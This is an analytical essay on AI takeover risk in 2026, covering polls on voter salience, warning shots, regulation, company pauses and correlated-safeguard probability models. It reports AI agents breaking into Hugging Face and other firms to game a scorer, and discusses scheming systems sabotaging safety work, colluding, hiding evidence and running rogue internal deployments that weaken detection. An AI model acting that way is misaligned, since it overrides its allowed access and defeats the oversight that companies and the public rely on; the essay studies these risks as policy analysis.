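Of 100 typical voters, about 27 would expect AI to end humanity, and only about 2 of those 27 would also treat AI as a top issue. About 4 others would treat it as a top issue for some other reason. Rounding makes these small numbers unreliable, but they suggest that most voters who treat AI as a top issue are not thinking about extinction.

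People who expect the end of humanity may still care more about grocery prices because they can act on those, while they may doubt that their vote could do anything about AI. They may also expect the disaster to be a long way off, or may have told the pollster something they had hardly thought about. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives.

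How much people seem to care about AI also depends on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the November congressional elections. That is far higher than 6%, but voters rated each issue separately and could call any number of them very important. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, just behind gun policy, while 84% called the economy very important. AI was very important to 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34% of those who preferred Republicans.

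Polls of people who voted show similar results. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) describes an Associated Press survey of roughly 100,000 voters. About six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote. In another poll, voters who had to pick one issue from a list chose the economy most often and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026).

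Data centres were more prominent, and were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Pew found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres near them, while 8% liked such leaders. Even among Republican voters, about three times as many disliked these leaders as liked them.

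Much of this opposition has little to do with takeover. In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who opposed a local data centre mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports that 53% of Americans were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact in 2026, up from 41% a year earlier.

Talking Points Memo treats opposition to data centres and fear of AI as separate. A company could win over many opponents of a data centre by paying for its own power supply or building somewhere else, and still train the same AI system. The two aren't completely separate, though, because CBS found that voters who expected AI to help society were more open to a data centre nearby.

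Voters who fear AI also have no obvious party to support. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans.

Salience can rise quickly, though. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. If AI follows the same pattern, today's 6% is a poor guide to how people would vote after a disaster.

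Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI salient. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have been enough, since voters still put the economy first less than four months later. But the attack did little visible harm to ordinary people, so it is weak evidence of how they would react to a failure that cut off their electricity or killed someone they knew.

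## Does public fear lead to action that lowers the risk?

Suppose a faulty AI system cuts off a city's electricity for two days. Frightened voters demand that politicians do something, and Congress passes a law that makes companies test their systems before using them. One of those tests then catches a system that would have done something much worse. The argument from public fear relies on a chain of events like this:

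1. AI fails visibly, or people become more uneasy about it without any single failure.
2. People demand action.
3. Governments make rules, or companies hold back.
4. The rules or the restraint make a takeover less likely.

If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would happen only about 24% of the time. But some steps can be skipped. An AI company whose own researchers are alarmed can hold back without waiting for voters to complain, and some of the restraint in 2026 seems to have happened this way.

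### Will there be a warning, and will people listen?

A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that shows people a danger they had doubted. The power cut would be a warning shot if people concluded from it that AI systems can get out of control, but not if they concluded only that the power company had bought bad software.

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander worries about that second reaction. If one cake-making robot goes insane, people may assume the others are fine. He compares this to a car company refusing to recall a faulty model, except that the cars would help hide the fault whenever they thought a regulator was watching.

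The coronavirus made Alexander a little more hopeful. He thinks it taught us that people never react appropriately, but can switch from underreacting to overreacting very quickly. Early in 2020 many American officials called the risk to the public low, and by early April more than 40 states had told residents to stay at home. Alexander also mentions the economist Milton Friedman's advice to have a plan ready and wait for a crisis. Frightened people take up whatever plan is available, so what they do depends a lot on who has written one.

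Pessimists object that a capable scheming AI won't cause a crisis, because it gains nothing from an obvious failure. Alexander mostly agrees, but he thinks people might get lucky if some AI has a fault in its reasoning rather than its aims and does something stupid that kills many people but not everyone.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a different kind of failure. The agents knew they were breaking the rules and were capable enough to break into another company, but they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. So a capable system with bad aims can still fail visibly if it doesn't consider the people who might be watching. This partly answers the pessimists, though we can't count on AI systems continuing to make this mistake.

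Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. She thought the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Later groups of agents could hide the evidence better, and AI companies could play down what remained. She expected that within about six months the leading agents would be able to set up a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents that keeps running inside an AI company without its permission. Those agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them.

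Her claim that there may be no more warnings is hard to check, because a year without reported incidents could mean that AI systems had become either safer or better at hiding. More incidents came to light after July. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, and attempts on a Canadian government website that resembled the earlier behaviour of OpenAI's agents. But the break-ins by Google's models had happened in May, so news of them in September doesn't show that companies can still catch newer models.

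### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and had no detectable effect on the health of people nearby, but it frightened people nationwide. The US nuclear regulator stopped licensing new reactors for almost a year and demanded better training and control rooms. By December, nuclear plant operators had set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. This is a very strong example for the optimists, because a visible failure that did little harm led to a safer industry.

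It also came close to ending the construction of new reactors in the US. The regulator didn't approve another one until 2012. Fear wasn't the only cause. Electricity companies had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, so the accident probably sped up a decline that had already begun.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler draws a less comforting lesson from nuclear history. He cites the argument that leading campaigners, including the chemist Linus Pauling, exaggerated the dangers of radiation and reactors because they opposed nuclear weapons. They failed to halt the arms race, but the fear they encouraged held back safer reactors that could have limited climate change. Drexler worries that people will make the same mistake with AI if they campaign for restrictions based on the false premise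 that nobody can use advanced AI safely until researchers solve alignment.

The campaigners did achieve something, because fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the US, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. But they kept testing underground and building more weapons, and the world's stockpile didn't peak until 1986. Governments dealt with the harm people feared, fallout in their children's milk, but not with the larger danger of nuclear war. An equivalent for AI would be a law that stopped AI systems from hacking into companies but let developers keep building more powerful systems.

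### Virus research after COVID-19

COVID-19 was a much bigger shock than Three Mile Island. It killed millions, and many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, although nobody has proved where it came from. If disasters reliably make people restrict the research that might cause the next one, we would expect governments to have moved quickly to limit experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

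Governments did not move quickly to restrict dangerous research on germs after Covid-19 appeared. The White House published broader rules for such research in May 2024, and President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous experiments in May 2025, more than five years after the first cases. His order mainly affected work that the US government pays for. By then, several countries had announced plans for new laboratories to handle the deadliest germs.

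In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of flu. Nobody died, but by October the government had paused funding for some of the riskiest virus experiments, a pause that lasted until December 2017. Strangely, several minor accidents led to restraint within months, while a pandemic took years to have a similar effect.

One likely reason is that everyone agreed about what had gone wrong in 2014. The origin of COVID-19 was uncertain, and people's views on it soon came to depend on their political party. Governments were also busy with the pandemic. Alexander is right that people went very quickly from doing too little to doing a great deal, but what they did was close schools and buy vaccines, which did nothing about risky research.

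Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a warning shot's effect depends more on whether people agree about its cause than on how much harm it does. People could agree on the cause of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible. If a company blamed human hackers or a rival country for a disaster, the public might learn much less from it, even if it killed many more people.

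### What governments and companies did about AI

A lot of restraint on AI in 2025 and 2026 had causes other than public fear:

| Response | What seems to have caused it | How it bears on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws, 2025 | Legislators and AI safety campaigners | Companies must disclose safety plans and serious incidents |
| Staggered release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Officials' worries about security | Limits who can use the model outside the company |
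| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Incidents and its researchers' concerns | Delay the most capable models, at least briefly |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Incidents, insiders' warnings and public pressure | Voluntary checks on how models behave |
| US–China talks, September 2026 | Unclear | Could prepare for a joint slowdown, but commit neither side to one |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | The company's own leaders | Delays one model by at least six weeks |
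| City votes on data centres, November 2026 | Mostly local complaints | Very little |

The state laws are the clearest example of action that came before public fear rose. California passed its law in September 2025 and New York signed its own that December, months before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone. California's law requires developers of the largest models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. This requirement is relevant to AI takeover, but neither law requires a company to get permission before training a model.

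The federal government started to intervene in June 2026, again before the attack. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Trump refuses to slow AI down, citing the risk that China will gain an advantage, but his officials have still delayed particular models. They did so for security reasons, and a delay doesn't stop a company from using the model itself. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

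The White House accord came at the end of September, after a summer of incidents. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have their own staff check that the controls work, and bring in outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary and only one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) argues that the White House was moving towards lighter regulation even as calls for stricter rules grew. An accord like this can weaken the third step of the chain, because politicians can point to it when voters ask why there is no law.

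It has since gained some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also promised controls to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. How much this lowers the risk depends on what the auditors can see and whether anyone acts on their findings.

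Public opinion seems to matter to the officials in charge. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Jay Clayton, who leads the task force Trump set up in October, says Americans want to know the government is policing AI. His group is considering whether to make companies report incidents. As an example, he cited Anthropic's agents sending the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during testing. An incident that harmless could easily have gone unnoticed a year earlier.

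### Restraint inside the companies

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and paused again in September after more misbehaviour by its agents. KTVU reports that the company also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. These decisions bear directly on takeover because they concern whether OpenAI can control its most capable models. Employees of AI companies have also warned the public, as in the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, so some of the public's fear probably came from insiders' alarm rather than causing it.

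In November, Anthropic moved the first stage of training its next model from that month to January, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. Public pressure may still have made it easier, and investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% that day.

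Six weeks is a short time for alignment research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as twelve weeks would have then. But in the earlier example with invented numbers, where AI help left safety research a year late, six weeks would close only about a ninth of that gap.

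### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped them in important races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that in Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many data centres, the winning candidates for governor and senator campaigned on voters' unease about the centres. But a strong national swing also helped Democrats, and voters cared more about the economy, so many of these candidates might have won anyway.

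Campaign spending is a poor guide to what voters wanted. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate does not establish a clear victory.

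The politicians' later actions are more informative. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state regulation that the group's funders oppose. The group had helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June primary. OpenAI's president then dropped a planned $25 million donation after the company's employees objected. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the industry's political groups were changing tactics even before the vote.

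Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, will enter Congress in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety group that plans to investigate AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. These changes should leave Congress better prepared to understand another warning shot, if there is one.

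### Bills that might have stopped the attack, and one that wouldn't

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

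Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Two days is little time to write a bill, so its sponsors were presumably already working on it. This shows a weakness in Friedman's advice, since the plan that is ready when a crisis comes may not fit it.

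Later proposals address the risk better. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, targets the route to takeover more directly than most proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to keep overseeing AI research, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research.

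Passing such a law will be hard. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most laws require. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where Democrats have at least 259 seats, so they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives. So far the SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor.

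The bill might also come too late, because most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it was signed. Even if Trump signed it on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but Trump's own Commerce Secretary would hold it.

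Some campaigners expect the case for unrestrained AI development to collapse suddenly, much as Alexander would predict. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Phil Aroneanu as saying that once this case breaks, it will "break dramatically". His group wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, so he has an obvious reason to predict this. Nat Purser, who works on AI auditing policy, claims more modestly that public interest and new state laws have made federal rules more likely than they were a year ago.

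### Fear of the wrong things

Voters may get rules that address their fears but do little to prevent an AI takeover. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy. That may protect patients, but it doesn't affect whether a misaligned system could seize power. The White House's proposals to Congress in March 2026 covered child safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Congress could pass all of them without reducing the risk of takeover.

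Data centres are the hardest case to judge, because AI does need them. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict their development. If such restrictions left AI companies with 10% less computing power for training, the best model would score about 0.7 points lower on the Epoch index, based on the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that ten times the computing power adds about 15 points. At the recent rate of progress, that is a delay of two and a half weeks. Even halving the computing power would delay progress by only about four months. The true delay could be longer, because these figures don't account for the computing power that companies use for experiments, but it could also be shorter, because companies can build somewhere else.

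The best reply is that voters' fear can be useful even if they don't understand AI takeover. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will be more afraid of opposing voters than of the industry's money. A representative who won because of electricity bills could then vote for an AI testing law written by specialists. This is plausible, and the SAFE draft is the kind of law they could vote for. But someone would have to connect the two issues, and a company might satisfy the voters first by paying for its own power station.

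### Competition with China

Rivalry between countries can override fear, because each may be more afraid of losing the race than of the technology. Trump gives China as his reason for not slowing down. Amodei wants to slow down but considers stopping "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, so an American company that repeated it many times would fall behind.

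The 1963 test ban treaty is some evidence that rivals can agree to restrain themselves. The US and the Soviet Union signed it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments. But each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, and it's much harder to tell from abroad what a data centre is being used to train. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. This could help them avoid misunderstanding a warning shot, though it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

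American politicians are also trying to widen the lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. Support for this grew in November after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, as Lau and colleagues describe. This came from fear of China and had little to do with fear of AI. Still, a longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful, though they could just as easily use it to stay further ahead.

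### Secrecy

If every disclosure brings angry voters and congressional hearings, companies have a reason to disclose less. Google didn't reveal that its Gemini model had broken into three companies until four months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Governments have similar reasons to disclose less. The White House finished its framework for testing advanced models in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

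El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU* reports that the US government's centre for testing AI has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also notes. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

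Openness can also spread between companies. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and found three break-ins. Laws can encourage disclosure by punishing companies more for hiding an incident than for having one. METR wants to go further and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, with access to the models, the full transcripts and the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

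Reporting rules only help with incidents a company knows about. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had detected the break-in and contacted the FBI. A rogue deployment that stayed inside an AI company would have no outside victim to notice and report it.

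## How far do the three arguments together lower the risk?

Scheming AI systems could make all three arguments fail at once, so even if each argument is fairly convincing, the remaining risk may not be very small. If AI help, the difficulty of collusion and public fear each halved the risk, only an eighth of it would remain, but that calculation assumes that the arguments fail for unrelated reasons.

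### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose that disaster is certain unless at least one of three things prevents it. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that AI help would prevent it with probability 0.5, the failure of AI systems to collude with probability 0.4, and public reaction with probability 0.3.

If the three safeguards are independent, the chance that all of them fail is:

(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21

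So 21% of the risk remains. Suppose there is a 30% chance that early AI systems are capable schemers. If they are, they would sabotage the help they give, cooperate with one another and avoid frightening anyone, so each safeguard would work only 10% of the time.

To keep the overall probabilities at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the safeguards have to work more often when the systems aren't schemers, with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.53 and 0.39. All three then fail 73% of the time with schemers and about 9.5% of the time without them. The total is:

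0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.095 = 0.285

About 28.5% of the risk remains, which is over a third more than before, although each safeguard is exactly as likely to work as it was. New evidence about scheming changes the result a lot:

| Chance that early systems are capable schemers | Share of the risk that remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 30% | 28.5% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 100% | 73% |

In this example, making scheming less likely lowers the risk more than strengthening a single safeguard does. Public reaction has a 0.39 chance of working if there are no schemers. If campaigners raised that chance to 0.6, the remaining risk would fall only from 28.5% to about 26%. Halving the chance of capable scheming would cut the remaining risk to 19%.

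The remaining risk depends on both the three original probabilities and how often the safeguards fail together. Half the risk would remain if the other two safeguards always failed whenever AI help did, and none would remain if the three never all failed together. Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent and one in ten if they always fail together.

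These percentages also apply only to an estimate that leaves out the three arguments. Alexander had all three in mind when he put the risk at about 33%, so multiplying his figure by 0.285 would count them twice.

### How the arguments affect one another

Safety engineers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety science has moved beyond this picture because it treats failures as random, whereas real risks depend on how a system is put together. If an AI company uses one model to do its safety research, check that research and look for security holes, a hidden fault in the model weakens all three safeguards at once.

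Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven ways of aligning AI and concluded that five could fail if models learned to deceive people early in training. One of the exceptions is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge and expose each other's mistakes. But debate fails if the systems collude. So the argument from help partly depends on the argument about collusion, because people need AI systems that will report one another's bad research. Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they stress that it is exploratory.

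Collusion can also make people safer if AI systems are bad at it. The discovery of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, gave lawmakers and AI companies a concrete reason to act. A clumsy plot can therefore fail and make the next one less likely to succeed. This benefit disappears if AI systems become good at hiding their plots, and it shrinks if companies stop plots without telling anyone.

People are more reluctant to slow AI down when it is useful. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what people give up to make AI safe. Going back to the AI systems of 2010 would prevent a takeover, but hardly anyone would be willing to give up that much. A pause also requires people to give up more as AI improves. If an AI system helps doctors find cancers, a pause could delay a better one, and people will notice that loss more easily than a catastrophe that didn't happen.

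Public fear could add a safeguard of its own and also make the technical safeguards less likely to fail together. Dung and Mai found that the alignment methods companies already use or could easily add share nearly all their weaknesses. Methods with different weaknesses tend to cost more or produce less capable systems, so a company that adopts them may fall behind its competitors. Governments could solve this problem by funding these methods or requiring every company to use them, and frightened voters could make governments more willing to do so.

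A slowdown could help or hurt safety research, depending on what people slow down. If companies stop training more capable models but keep using the ones they have, safety researchers get more time and still have help from AI systems. If a law also bans using the best existing models, researchers may lose much of that help and need a far longer pause.

Fear could even speed up the development of dangerous AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that after something like an AI-made bioweapon, governments would shut down civilian research on superintelligence and spend heavily on their own projects. They would then race one another for a technology that had just proved its military value. If each government put its best researchers on one secret project, fewer independent models could check one another and fewer outsiders could notice a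 problem.

### An estimate in five stages

People who estimate AI risk often multiply a series of probabilities. One well-known example is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligent AI. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, disagreed with the book's near-certainty and listed five ways in which people might avoid disaster:

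| What might prevent disaster | Chance that it does, if everything above it has failed | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI does something frightening and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Even superintelligent AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

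He considers 2.6% a terrible risk and wants the world to do much more about it. He was still defending the figure in February 2026, in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*.

His list includes versions of two of the three arguments but has no separate stage for collusion. He expects AI systems to help with alignment research for years before they become dangerous, and he expects near misses to frighten people into a ban.

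Harms thinks Adelstein has counted some of the evidence twice. Adelstein expects better alignment methods to work partly because people can shape an AI system's aims with reinforcement learning, which trains by reward and punishment. But those methods matter only if ordinary training, which already relies on reinforcement learning, has failed, and that failure should make us less hopeful about similar methods.

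He also objects that the 60% chance of a shutdown covers several separate events. The AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, enough of them have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to keep the technology banned afterwards. If each has an 80% chance, all five happen only about a third of the time. Using that figure instead of 60% raises Adelstein's final estimate from 2.6% to about 4.4%.

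Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* comes from the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Multiplying a 50% chance for each stage would give Trump less than a 2% chance overall, but he won. A candidate who gets through three stages probably has more support than forecasters thought, so he is more likely to get through the rest.

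People also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. The same habit can make disaster look very likely. Harms describes someone who assumes a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds cautious, and ends up with a 63% chance of extinction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes a similar criticism of arguments that list many separate ways for something to happen. Harms's five requirements for a shutdown are open to the criticism of multiple-stage arguments, since a world that has united against a frightening AI is probably more likely to win and to keep the ban.

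Adelstein replies that he didn't assume the stages were independent, because he estimated each one on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed. He's right that multiplying probabilities in this way is valid. The hard part is changing the later estimates enough. The example with three safeguards and a 30% chance of schemers shows how large the change can be:

| Safeguard | Chance that it works | Chance that it works once those above it have failed |
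|---|---|---|
| AI help | 50% | 50% |
| Failure of AI systems to collude | 40% | 30% |
| Public reaction | 30% | 19% |

If AI help fails, the chance that the systems are schemers rises from 30% to 54%, and if they also manage to collude, it rises to 69%. Public reaction is then much less likely to work than it seemed at first. Similar changes could nearly triple Adelstein's total. It would rise to 7.6% if the failure of ordinary training cut the chance that better methods work from 70% to 50%, and the failure of both cut the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 30%. These replacement figures are also invented, so they only illustrate how sensitive the total is to such changes.

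*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related criticism of *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), which models human survival as depending on several layers of safety. Grossi argues that even someone with no idea how well each layer works should expect a higher risk than the model first seems to imply, because the layers are related.

The choice of method can matter more than a year of evidence. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a blogger works through eleven claims that would each make disaster less likely if true. A year earlier, the blogger had calculated a risk of 37.5% from these claims, but cut it to 3.38% for reasons such as the failure of past predictions of doom. In 2026 the claims gave 42.2%. The blogger then dropped most of the earlier reasons for cutting the figure and took a weighted average with the superforecasters, people with a strong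 record of prediction:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

With the previous year's discount, the answer would have been about 4%. The blogger calls the 60% weight "largely arbitrary". The average also combines estimates of different events, because the superforecasters' 0.88% is their median estimate of the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that such probabilities are a "gut feeling". The decimals suggest far more precision than the method has, but the calculation at least lets others see which guesses matter.

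Some of the new evidence was encouraging. The blogger thought the incidents of 2026 had served as warning shots, and became more hopeful that people could identify and stop a misaligned system, but still gave this only a 30% chance.

### Risks that need no collusion

Harms also objects that the five stages leave out some ways for things to go badly. The three arguments for lower risk leave them out too.

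If one AI system becomes powerful enough to take over alone, the difficulty of AI collusion won't stop it. Harms worries that even if nearly all superintelligent systems were aligned, a single one that wanted power could threaten to release a weapon that kills everyone. Other AI systems could still help people build defences, but they would have to work against the most capable attacker. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That finding is good evidence about today's danger, but it is very weak evidence about whether one future system could get far ahead of the rest.

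The three arguments are mainly about the AI itself, but people could also use AI to kill or to seize power. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who intends it: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. They point out that humanity has to prevent all five kinds to survive.

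Adelstein puts the risk from these other uses of AI at about 8%, three times his figure for misaligned AI. By his estimates, solving misalignment completely would remove only about a quarter of the total risk.

Better defences would also help against human attackers, but alignment research could help a dictator by producing AI systems that reliably do what he wants. Someone planning a coup today needs soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If obedient AI systems could do their work, far fewer people would be in a position to stop the plot. An AI system that refuses to help its owner seize power would be much safer in this respect than one that obeys every order, but people would have to agree on what it should refuse.

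Humanity could also lose control without anybody planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that steady, ordinary improvements in AI could erode people's influence over the systems society depends on. Suppose companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments come to rely on taxes from those companies instead of from workers. Politicians then have less reason to listen to ordinary people. People could end up unable to change course even if each decision looked sensible and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

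AI help could speed up a gradual loss of human influence, since people will hand over more work and decisions to AI as it becomes more useful. Obstacles to collusion wouldn't prevent this loss, because it can happen without AI systems colluding. Public pressure has a better chance of preventing it, especially if many people lose their jobs while their votes still matter. But a gradual loss may never produce an event as clear as the attack on Hugging Face, and a government could calm voters with generous payments while the voters' power continued to shrink.

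*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption may be wrong, because a society whose institutions were failing might struggle to keep its chip factories and power stations running. AI progress could then stall before people lost control for good, though such a collapse would itself be a disaster.
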